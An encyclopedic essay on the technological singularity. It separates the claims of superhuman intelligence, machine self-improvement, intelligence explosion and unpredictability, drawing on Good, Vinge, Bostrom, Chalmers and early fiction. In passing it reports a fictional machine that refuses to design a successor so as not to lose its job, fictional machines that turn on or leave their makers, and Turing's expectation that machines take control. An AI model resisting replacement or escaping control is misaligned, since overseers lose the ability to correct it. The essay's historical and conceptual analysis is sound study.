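# The separate claims inside the idea of a technological singularity: superhuman intelligence, self-improving machines, intelligence explosion and unpredictability

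## Four claims under one word

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a supposed turning point at which machine intelligence, or technical progress in general, changes the world beyond anything people have experienced. Writers have used the term for at least four claims: machines will surpass human intelligence, machines will improve machines, this will happen explosively fast, and nobody can predict what follows. A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others, and evidence for one often has no bearing on another.

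The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary. John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the early theory of computing, died in 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

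Ulam's sentence describes acceleration and a limit to human affairs in their present form. It does not mention thinking machines, let alone ones that think better than people, or any mechanism by which technology drives its own advance. Read strictly, it does not even include unpredictability, because Ulam wrote that human affairs could not *continue*, and people can sometimes foresee an ending. Just before this sentence, he directly quotes von Neumann, who feared that "the interests of humanity may change" and that curiosity about science might die out. Although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata, the passage is about what people will value and does not mention computers.

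It is also uncertain who chose the word "singularity", because Ulam reported what the conversation centred on without saying whether he or von Neumann chose the term. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2016) credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing it in a 1983 opinion article. In the reading list to a set of talk notes, Vinge (2005) described Ulam's memoir as a case of von Neumann using the word, which is plausible but goes beyond what Ulam wrote.

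Von Neumann himself published a related idea in 1955, in the Fortune article *Can we survive technology*. He argued that in the first half of the twentieth century the accelerating industrial revolution had run into an absolute limit to its safe expansion, though he expressly denied that technical progress as such had reached a limit. Industry had grown safely as long as it could spread over more territory and into larger political units, and that room had run out. He then proposed to speculate about the technologies of the next quarter-century, which suggests he did not think the future was impossible to foresee.

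### The mathematical sense

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function becomes infinite or stops being well behaved. The function 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. Its value is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it has no value at zero. The absolute value of x stays finite at zero, but its graph is a V whose slope jumps from −1 to +1 there, so it has no slope at the corner itself.

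In mathematics, a quantity has a finite-time singularity if it grows without limit as a particular date approaches. An example is 1/(T − t), where T is a fixed date and t is today's, both in years. It equals 0.1 ten years before T, 1 a year before, 12 a month before and 365 a day before, and it has no finite value at T. By contrast, a quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every two years, is finite at every date, and no date on its curve is special. Growth can therefore be very fast, and keep getting faster in absolute terms, without a mathematical singularity.

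Ulam's adjective, "essential", also has a technical meaning. For functions of a complex variable (a number with a real and an imaginary part), the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point* distinguishes a pole, where the function goes to infinity, from an essential singularity, where it has no limit, finite or infinite. A standard example is e raised to the power 1/z, which grows without bound as z approaches zero from the positive side but shrinks towards zero as z approaches from the negative side. By a theorem of Picard, a function takes every finite value, with at most one exception, infinitely often in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small.

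If Ulam chose the term with that in mind, he was describing a point near which behaviour does not settle toward anything, which is quite unlike a curve shooting upward. This reading should not carry much weight, even though both men were mathematicians and used the language of their field. Ulam (1957) sent a first draft of the memoir to Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957 and apologised that it was "written in haste" to meet a deadline and still uncorrected. He may have used "essential" to mean only "fundamental".

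The next page of the memoir has a better clue to the mathematical side of the metaphor. Ulam wrote there that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function known in one region into the next, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Singular point* defines a singular point as an obstacle to that extension. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, but together they suggest what unpredictability might mean. Forecasting extends a known pattern, and a singularity would be the point where the pattern can no longer be extended.

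Even in mathematics, a single singular point blocks only the paths that run through it, and mathematicians can often continue a function around it. The function 1/z, for example, is undefined at zero but well known on both sides. Only a natural boundary, a curve made up of singular points, stops continuation altogether. Forecasts also fail without any such obstacle. According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly accurate, but he wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it.

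### The physical sense

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a singularity is a breakdown of spacetime itself. Physicists have no agreed strict definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). They usually call a spacetime singular if it contains a path that cannot be extended and that ends after a finite time for an observer following it. Sing
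ularities often involve infinities as well. For example, the curvature of spacetime grows without bound at the centre of a standard black hole. But no kind of runaway curvature that physicists know how to define is necessary or sufficient for a path to end in this way.

Physicists also disagree about whether a singularity is a real feature of the world or a failure of the theory. Many think it marks the place where the theory stops working, and that the world carries on in some way the theory cannot describe. There is a precedent in Newton's theory, which gives an infinite gravitational potential at a point particle, and nobody treats that as a discovery about particles.

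The popular image of the singularity as something nobody can see past comes from another part of the black hole, the event horizon. Nothing that crosses this surface can return or send a signal back out. A distant watcher never sees a falling traveller cross it, because the traveller's signals arrive at ever longer intervals and fade. The traveller notices nothing unusual as she crosses.

The comparison with a horizon fits technology rather well in one respect. The future beyond some point may be opaque to people who haven't reached it, while those who live through the change find each day much like the day before. But the comparison fits badly when it comes to signals. None reach the present from *any* future date, yet people can forecast next Tuesday because the rules that hold now will still hold then. So the case for unpredictability has to rest on a change in those rules, not on the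 comparison.

Vinge borrowed from mathematics the idea of "a place where some regularity property is lost", and added that things don't necessarily become infinite there. He borrowed from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This is a much weaker claim than saying that what lies beyond is unknowable.

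In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" had led people to assume that the idea involves a mathematical singularity, where something becomes infinite, and to dismiss it as unphysical. He thought that few writers, if any, believed in literally infinite progress. The objection applies only to those who do.

The borrowed word "singularity" illustrates two of the four claims. The curve that shoots up before a fixed date illustrates explosive speed, and the rule that fails illustrates unpredictability. The word doesn't illustrate superhuman intelligence or self-improvement, because neither of the sciences it was borrowed from uses it for anything to do with minds or with machines that build machines. Those two ideas have a separate history, in which the best-known document is the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument. Vinge's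 1993 essay did the most to connect them to the word.

### A level, a process, a rate and a limit on knowledge

Superhuman intelligence means ability beyond the best humans, either in a stated domain or in all intellectual work. The term describes a level of ability, not how machines reach it, how long they take, or whether they will go further. The domain matters because a machine can be far better than every human at one task and useless at another.

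Self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to making better AI systems, at any speed and with any amount of human help. A program that helps engineers lay out the chips on which its successor will run meets this definition, even if the engineers do nine-tenths of the work and the program can do nothing else.

The claim of explosive speed is that self-improvement will turn into an intelligence explosion, in which each gain brings the next one sooner and growth accelerates sharply. Three successive gains of equal size that take twelve months each would be self-improvement at a steady pace, whereas gains that take twelve months, then eight, then five would fit the pattern an explosion requires, for as long as the pattern lasts. In a special case called a speed explosion, the machines shorten their own design cycle by becoming faster, without becoming better at thinking.

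In his notes, Vinge separated the level of intelligence from the rate at which it is reached. He defined the event as the arrival of creativity and intellect surpassing those of present-day humans, which is a level. He then asked how long the transition would take. The passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI is generally called "takeoff". A soft takeoff would take years, and people might dispute when it began and ended, while a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours. Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, so for him the outcome depended mostly on the rate.

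Unpredictability is the claim that people today cannot know what happens after some point. Unlike the other three claims, it is about the observer rather than the machine. It is incomplete until someone specifies who is predicting and what they are trying to predict. A forecaster might be quite sure that machines will overtake humans within twenty years and equally sure that nothing useful can be known about daily life after that. Examining the machines alone could not show whether the second belief was right.

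A single sentence can combine several of these claims in a way that makes them hard to tell apart. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above human levels, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn. This definition covers the speed of the increase, the level it reaches and the process that produces it, but leaves out unpredictability. A critic who showed that the increase would be slow would have refuted the definition, but the claims about level and process could still be true.

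A fifth idea, accelerating change, often appears alongside these four. It is the broader thesis that technology as a whole progresses ever faster, with or without AI, and it is mostly what Ulam's sentence expresses. Writers on the singularity tend to use it as a premise. They argue that computing hardware has improved exponentially, that the trend will continue for some decades, and that machines more intelligent than people will result. Vinge's notes make this argument but also include a good reason to doubt it. He suggested that the maximum effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware power would then raise that maximum by the same fixed amount, so a machine about a thousand times as powerful would raise it by only ten such steps. Even if hardware kept improving exponentially, software would improve only linearly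 and might never reach the human level. Vinge listed this among the ways the singularity might fail to happen.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Suppose a company that develops AI systems reports that an AI wrote most of its code last year. If the figure is right, it is evidence of self-improvement, because that code goes into making the next system. It doesn't show that the AI is superhuman, since the AI may have written routine code to the engineers' designs, at a standard well below that of the best programmers. Finding out would require giving the AI and those programmers the same tasks. Nor does the figure show that progress is speeding up, as an intelligence explosion would require. If the engineers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, the AI's share of the code could rise from a tenth to nine-tenths without new systems appearing any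 more often. Unpredictability depends on how well people can forecast AI progress, which the figure doesn't measure. A forecaster who had predicted the figure two years in advance would have some reason to think that later progress is still predictable.

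## Superhuman intelligence as a claim about ability

Testing the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence requires knowing which people the machine has to beat, at what, and by how much. Writers have answered these questions differently, so a system that one writer would call superhuman can fall well short of another's standard.

The earliest definition still in wide use comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It says that an ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and Vinge (1993) quoted it in full in *Technological Singularity*. The word "all" makes this a strict test. A machine that beat everyone at mathematics, law and engineering but wrote worse novels than the best novelist would fail it. Outdoing one gifted generalist would not be enough either, because the machine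 must also beat the best specialist in each activity. The comparison is with individuals, so the machine doesn't have to outperform many people working together, as in a university. Good set no condition on how fast the machine arrives or who builds it. He counted machine design among the intellectual activities and based his argument about self-improvement on that, but a machine able to design other machines would qualify even if it never did so.

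Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field". "Practically every" is weaker than "all", so a superintelligence could still be worse than people at a few things. But Bostrom named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a brilliant theorem-prover that couldn't calm an angry customer would not qualify. It's less clear whether Good would have counted calming a customer as an intellectual activity. Bostrom left open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it is a computer, a network of computers, laboratory-grown brain tissue or something else.

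In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom kept the demanding standard and divided the idea into three forms. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the first as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence is qualitatively much smarter than people, and *Quality superintelligence* adds that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind, which excludes a machine that takes a century to produce one profound answer.

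*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains that each form of superintelligence is best suited to different tasks. Collective superintelligence works well on tasks that can be split into parts, while quality superintelligence covers tasks that humans can't do in practice. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. Even if he was right, a system that might one day build a better thinker doesn't yet have that thinker's abilities.

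In his 2010 analysis of the singularity, Chalmers defined three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The definition of AI+ sets no minimum margin, so a machine slightly more intelligent than any human would qualify without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so a system could reach any level without understanding or experiencing anything. He also fixed the human baseline at present standards, because otherwise people with brain implants could keep raising it and machines might never exceed it.

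All three levels assume that intelligence is a single quantity that people and machines can have more or less of. Chalmers accepted that this might be false and proposed comparing systems by specific cognitive capacities instead, such as programming or some kind of reasoning. That approach does not require any further fact about whether a machine is superhuman overall.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a higher standard in one respect, describing an intelligence explosion as leading to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". An AI that could outperform any individual scientist, but not all scientists working together with their libraries and instruments, would meet Good's definition but not this one.

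None of these definitions mentions computing power, although early forecasts relied heavily on it. Bostrom estimated the brain's capacity at no more than about 10^17 operations per second by multiplying the number of neurons, the connections per neuron, the rate of signals and the information in each signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec got 10^14 by scaling up from the human retina. Either estimate might help predict when adequate hardware will arrive. But without suitable software, a computer that reached that speed would be no more capable than before, and Bostrom wrote that superintelligence requires both hardware and software.

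### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge used "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind of roughly human quality running at a much higher speed. He imagined such a mind locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that, given years of its own time, it would find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better mind, not just a faster one, but he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like.

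Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast. At a million times normal speed, it would live through a thousand years in under nine hours, but Vinge doubted that all that living would add up to any human insight. If he was right, extra time does not reduce some differences between minds, and a very fast human mind might compare to a strongly superhuman machine as the fast dog's mind does to a human's.

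In 1998 the philosopher Max More used the example of a sped-up dog to argue against Vinge's larger scenario. He accepted that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily once machines reached human level, since engineers could speed them up, but he denied that strong superhumanity would come with it. A fast dog still couldn't play chess or solve differential equations, he argued, and a fast human would still have a limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning and have to wait for experiments to finish. More thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world, while millions of them working together would bring swift improvements without a radical break.

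In an email discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge conceded part of this for uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. He wrote that uploading in its most conservative form gives only weak superhumanity, and that the uploaded people "would not become much greater within themselves". To the outside world, however, a form of superhumanity would exist. An employer who gets a year's work back within a few hours has no particular reason to care whether the mind that did it thought faster or more deeply than a human.

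The definitions differ on whether an average engineer running a million times faster is superintelligent. Bostrom would call the engineer a speed superintelligence. Chalmers stipulated that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, so he would class the engineer as AI and nothing higher. Good's wording could support either answer, depending on whether doing the same work in less time counts as surpassing it.

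The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity is arguably less deep than Vinge's example of the dog suggests. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation one step at a time, including those of a far better mind, if that mind is a program. A dog can't do this at any speed. Perhaps, then, the gap between dogs and people has no equivalent above the human level, and any mind beyond ours would only be faster. But the person following the steps needn't understand them, and the work might take longer than the universe has existed. Vinge's distinction therefore still matters in practice, because some improvements come from running the same mind faster and others require a different mind.

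### Overtaken by machines that people build

Two writers before Good predicted that machines would overtake people, without relying on the idea that machines would design their own successors. The first was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, he argued that people were creating their own successors by making machines more capable every day, and that machines would eventually hold supremacy over the world.

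In Butler's letter, machines improve through human effort. People breed them much as they breed cattle, choosing the better ones and improving on them. He observed that machines already helped to make other machines, but he meant Victorian machine tools, which did no designing, and he joked that courtship between engines was still very remote. He expected people to find themselves the inferior race in the course of ages. He also predicted something closer to dominance than to superior intellect. He wrote that machines would gain a self-regulating power that would serve them as intellect has served people, which compares the roles of the two without claiming that machines would reason better than people.

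Butler returned to the subject in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. In the treatise that persuaded its people to do so, the imaginary author is more worried about time. He doesn't fear any existing machine, only how quickly machines are changing. He claims that machines develop faster than animals and plants, but not that each improvement brings the next one sooner. People still cause the improvements, and he compares their part in the reproduction of machines to that of the bees that red clover needs to set seed. It is hard to tell how much of this Butler believed, because the novel also includes a reply by a second author, who sees machines as merely extra limbs.

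Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture in Manchester. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should therefore expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity* and classes it as a "potentially rapid transition" to machine takeover. That is fair to the claim about outstripping us, but Turing didn't say when the machines would take control. His "not long" also describes only how soon machines would pass the human level, not whether their progress would keep accelerating.

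Turing's two reasons were that the machines would not die and that they could talk to each other to sharpen their wits. He was thinking of machines that learn from experience, at first with a human teacher. Their conversations would come close to self-improvement in the broad sense, since machines would be contributing to the ability of other machines. But they improve by learning, and no machine in the passage designs another.

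### An engine, a company and a million researchers

A chess program is superhuman only at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and later programs play far better than any person. None of them comes close to meeting Good's standard of "all", Bostrom's "practically every field" or Chalmers's AI+. Chess programs still blur the line between weak and strong superhumanity, because a program that examines more positions in the same time usually chooses better moves. Engineers can therefore improve a program's play by making it faster, and its opponent sees only that the moves are better.

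In 1993, Vinge guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. Chalmers's rule for mixed systems counts a mind with technological extensions as artificial if the technology is part of how it thinks, and as AI+ if it is intelligent enough. Yet few people would say that office workstations brought about superhuman intelligence. Full marks show that the test has no harder questions left to answer, and a scientist with a computer may still be no better than other scientists at discovering something new.

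Companies are harder to dismiss as superhuman. In the 1998 email discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that superhuman organisations already exist. He wrote that firms regularly produce things no single person can fully understand, such as a Boeing 747. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions that rest on a superhuman amount of earlier work by others. Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity had already happened, or was under way as a product of language, money, writing and law. Three days later, Vinge recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference who thought this version of the singularity had happened centuries ago.

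In the paper he revised that October, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The reading-group notes give a more everyday example. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee may react at once, but no faster than anyone guarding their own gum. Any extra intelligence the company has went into its procedures months or years earlier.

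Bostrom's reply shows only that a company is not superhuman in every domain. In a stated domain such as designing airliners, Sullivan is surely right that a company can be superhuman. His argument is weaker as a claim about the singularity, because the ability he describes consists of human thought and stops when the staff stop working. Bostrom's later category of collective superintelligence includes groups but excludes present companies, because a group must vastly outperform any current cognitive system, existing companies included, across many very general domains.

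Suppose, finally, that a laboratory runs a million copies of an average researcher at normal speed. Each copy is AI in Chalmers's sense, but not AI+. Whether the million together are superhuman depends partly on whether they count as one machine or many. Good (1962) remarked that if machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Counted as one, the group might qualify as a collective superintelligence.

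What the department could achieve depends on the work. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, which a person sped up tenfold would do in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Groups also often benefit from members with different knowledge and approaches. Identical copies would lack that variety, at least until they had worked apart for a while.

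A million average researchers do not achieve a million times as much as one. A commenter on the same page estimated, from four lists of important advances, that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, but that is too strong. The estimate depends on what the list-makers thought significant, and another commenter, who worked on graphene, pointed out that the easy experiments in a field come first and each later one is more difficult. Without today's larger number of scientists, progress might have been slower still.

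### Superhuman on some tests

The AI systems of late 2026 are much broader than a chess engine but still uneven, beating the best humans on some tests and failing on others. Contests held in 2025 show how much a judgment that AI has outperformed humans can depend on the test conditions. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest world finals that September, student teams of three had five hours to solve twelve problems, and the best team solved eleven. OpenAI reported that its models solved all twelve within the same time limit, in a separate track that the organisers supervised, though they needed nine attempts at the hardest problem.

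Two months earlier, at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, the programmer Przemysław Dębiak had beaten an OpenAI model, which finished second, in a ten-hour contest to solve a single optimisation problem. That same July, a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' time limit. The official graders gave it a gold-medal score, though a few teenage contestants solved all six problems.

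Only the student programming contest result shows superhuman intelligence in a stated domain, and only if that domain is short programming problems and the best student teams can represent the best programmers. The best human won in Tokyo, where the task was also programming. The field changes a lot in a year, so neither the loss in Tokyo nor the unsolved olympiad problem shows what systems in late 2026 can do. The wins remain better evidence of what current systems can do, but only under the conditions in which they were achieved.

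People easily read too much into a machine's score in a programming contest because they interpret it as they would a person's. A student who wins an international programming contest is probably good at many other kinds of intellectual work, since human abilities tend to be correlated. Chalmers warned that these correlations need not hold in artificial systems. A machine's contest score is therefore weaker evidence about its judgement, or its skill at running a meeting, than the same score would be for a person, and someone would have to test those abilities directly.

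A system that does worse than people at even one intellectual activity fails Good's definition, and present systems still do worse at some. Bostrom allows exceptions without specifying how many, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a superintelligence exists. For some purposes the disagreement would hardly matter. Good's argument about self-improvement requires only that a machine surpass everyone at designing AI systems, and a machine could do that but fail Bostrom's 1998 definition because it had poor social skills.

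## Machines that improve machines: Good's argument and its premises

I. J. Good needed only three sentences for the best-known argument that self-improvement would turn into an intelligence explosion. They come near the start of his 1965 paper, most of which is about artificial neural networks, memory and the way a brain might store meaning. Set out as separate steps, Good's argument runs as follows:

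1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

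Step 1 is a definition, and few people would deny step 2. Step 3 is reasonable but not certain. People designed the machine, and the machine is a much better designer than they are, so it should be able to go further than they did. This assumes that they used a method a better designer could extend. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had remarked that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and being better at copying would not produce anything superior to the brain. By 1965 he thought that the designers would have to understand more about the brain, thought, or both.

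The biggest gap is between "could" in step 3 and "would" in step 4. Designing one better machine is a single improvement, but an explosion requires a long series of improvements that arrive faster and faster. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and the next ones gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Step 3 is true because every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. Step 3 would also be true if the gains were equal but never came any sooner, and that would not be an explosion either.

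Good needed at least four more premises to get from step 3 to step 4. Improvement must remain possible, and its difficulty must not grow faster than the designers' ability. Some human or machine must also do the work, and slow experiments or scarce hardware must not hold it up.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered a ceiling that would leave machines able to translate languages and write music, but without the inspiration of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. If it did, he wrote, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. This ceiling would prevent people from building an ultraintelligent machine at all. A ceiling slightly above the best humans would be worse for his argument, because people could build the machine but it would have little room to improve. Good came close to this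 possibility in a note, where he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large.

Good paid less attention to the rising difficulty of research. An editor of the 1962 volume added a bracketed comment that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time. The editor's example was psychical research, but the point applies equally to AI design. Yudkowsky (2013) made this issue the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its gains in thinking to design better thinkers.

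Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His reply covers a machine that fears replacement, but not one that has no interest in improving or whose owners forbid it. The intelligence explosion depends more on what people tell machines to do when those machines are more docile.

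Good's argument does not address delays from experiments and manufacturing, although his own figures suggest they could be serious. He put the cost of simulating every neuron in a brain at about a hundred billion dollars. He also cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and guessed that builders of an ultraintelligent machine would be lucky to raise a thousandth of that. If each successor cost as much, raising the money and making the parts might take years, even if the design took only an afternoon.

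Good also changed what he meant by an explosion. In 1959 he described one in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology and people no longer need to work. In 1962 he predicted an "explosive development in science", with giant strides every month in medicine and other fields, and defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever occurred in any science. Monthly strides that never became more frequent would satisfy that definition, but they would not be an intelligence explosion in the sense of each gain bringing the next one sooner.

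In 1959, Good expected a sudden change because he thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having many exceedingly good ones. Such a threshold could produce a sudden jump without feedback, even if no machine ever designed another. Good concluded that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was important because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

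### How good a designer the machine must be

The argument about self-improvement requires superhuman skill only at designing machines, so Good could have made it without his definition of ultraintelligence. He had done so in 1959, when he wrote only that once a machine was "good enough", people could set it to design a better one. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom suggested more exactly that the feedback might begin when an AI becomes better at AI design than the team of programmers that brought it to that point.

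The narrower condition has a drawback, though, because making an AI system involves more than designing it. Someone has to choose which results to pursue, negotiate for electricity, run the chip factory and notice when a test is measuring the wrong thing. A machine that surpasses people only at design could produce a hundred good designs a day for a company that can try two of them. Good's definition requires the machine to surpass people at "all" intellectual activities, so no intellectual task would have to wait for a person, but physical work could still cause delays.

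Good's claim about the last invention requires the full definition. If the machine excels only at AI design, people must keep developing vaccines and designing bridges until the machine or one of its successors learns to do so.

Self-improvement without an explosion needs no superhuman skill, so it can begin well before machines surpass people at AI design or at anything else.

### Docility and prediction

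In Good's argument, the explosion would follow whether or not the machine was docile. He attached the condition of docility only to his claim about the last invention. People could safely stop inventing only if the machine told them how to keep it under control. This condition is somewhat circular, because people most need advice about control when the machine is uncooperative, which is also when they should not trust its advice.

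Later writers often leave the condition out. Yudkowsky's quotation of the passage, for example, ends just before it. A Gizmodo article points out this omission and adds that writers also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thus saw danger both in having the machine and in going without it. In 1959 he had written that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Three years later he wanted a single machine under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

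Two remarks in Good's 1965 paper come close to claiming unpredictability, but he did not argue for it. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design later ones and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", which is a question about engineering. He also wrote that the explosion would transform society in an "unimaginable way", but gave no argument for this. Elsewhere he predicted freely. In the 1962 essay he foresaw unemployment caused by efficient robots, overpopulation once machines had eliminated disease, and an American and a Russian machine that would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one.

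Good expected an ultraintelligent machine too early. In 1962 he guessed a date of 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that one would exist before the end of the century. These errors count against his estimates of how soon people could build the machine, but they don't test his claims about what would happen after that, since nobody has built one yet.

### Earlier versions of the loop

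Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, where the idea was more than thirty years old. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin trace the history of machines that reproduce and evolve. Their examples show how the idea of improvement by design emerged from the idea of improvement by selection. In about 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine that could learn and perhaps make others like itself. Its descendants would differ slightly, by accident rather than design, and those best suited to their surroundings would last longest. In S. Fowler Wright's 1929 story *Automata*, machines have gained the ability to design their own offspring.

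In the story *The Last Evolution* (1932), the American writer John W. Campbell described the process generation by generation. Invaders from another star attack the solar system, and Earth's thinking machines pool their scientific knowledge to build a new kind of brain, F-1. F-1 builds F-2, which has unlimited memory, but wrecks its own generators in doing so. F-2 decides that F-1 isn't worth repairing because "my type is better". It then builds a machine for giving orders and finally a being of pure force, which sends the invaders home.

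Each of Campbell's machines is a better thinker than the last and uses its ability to make the next one, which is the process Good described. The sequence takes only a few days, but the steps do not get steadily faster. The older machines need a day to build F-1, F-1 needs only moments to build F-2, and F-2 then works for a day and a night on the being of force. The machines also depend on people for their best ideas, since both F-1's discovery and F-2's last creation start from hints by a human scientist, Roal.

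The story also includes a failure of control. F-2's first attempt at a being of force announces that it can exist alone and fires on F-2, which survives only because it has a huge power plant it can use to destroy the being. In Campbell's 1935 story *The Machine*, which Taylor and Dorin also discuss, the inhabitants of another planet tell a thinking machine to make better versions of itself. The resulting machine serves them so well that they lose their intelligence and their ability to look after themselves, and it leaves for their own good.

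John von Neumann gave the loop a more technical form in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which his colleague Arthur Burks published in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He asked how an automaton, an idealised machine, could build another at least as complex as itself. He concluded that automata below a critical size can build only simpler ones, but that above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and more capable. Good's "critical size" of 1959 may echo this, or both men may have borrowed the phrase from nuclear physics. Von Neumann was writing about complexity, though, and a more complex automaton is not necessarily more intelligent.

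Good had worked out most of his argument before 1965. The 1962 essay describes people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a baby, and then only a little more on one with that of a baby Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design one that is larger and far more economical. In 1965 Good added the definition of ultraintelligence and the condition that the machine be docile, but kept the same loop.

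### Four ways for AI to improve AI

Later writers have used "self-improvement" for several arrangements that differ in what changes and in how much people have to do.

One is a single program that rewrites itself, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called a seed AI. He was already using the term in *Re* (Yudkowsky, 1998), an email about Vinge's ideas. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might begin with minimal intelligence and reach the human level or beyond after many rounds. Good's machine is already superhuman when it starts designing machines, whereas a seed AI becomes superhuman, if it ever does, by improving itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed types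 of self-improving software and the limits computation places on them.

A program that rewrites itself must also be able to test whether the new version is better. Good saw a form of this problem in 1959, when he asked how a machine could recognise that it had improved its methods of classification. A measure of improvement is easy to write for a narrow task such as sorting points into clusters. There is no agreed measure for general intelligence, and a program that relies on a bad one may score steadily higher on it while getting worse at everything else.

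In another arrangement, a system designs a separate successor, as F-1 does in Campbell's story. The old system stays intact, so someone can compare the two before switching. This arrangement fits present AI better than a program editing its own code does, because the abilities of a large neural network lie mostly in billions of numbers set by training. To improve such a network, an AI would probably change the training procedure or the data and train a new one, at considerable expense.

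AI tools can also speed up human researchers. In 1962 Good observed that programmers had become able to modify their programs in minutes rather than weeks, and he expected this to make work on artificial intelligence grow exponentially for about eight years. He later wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would probably come from people and machines working very closely together. In this kind of improvement loop, people still choose the problems and judge the answers, so the loop can't run faster than they do those tasks.

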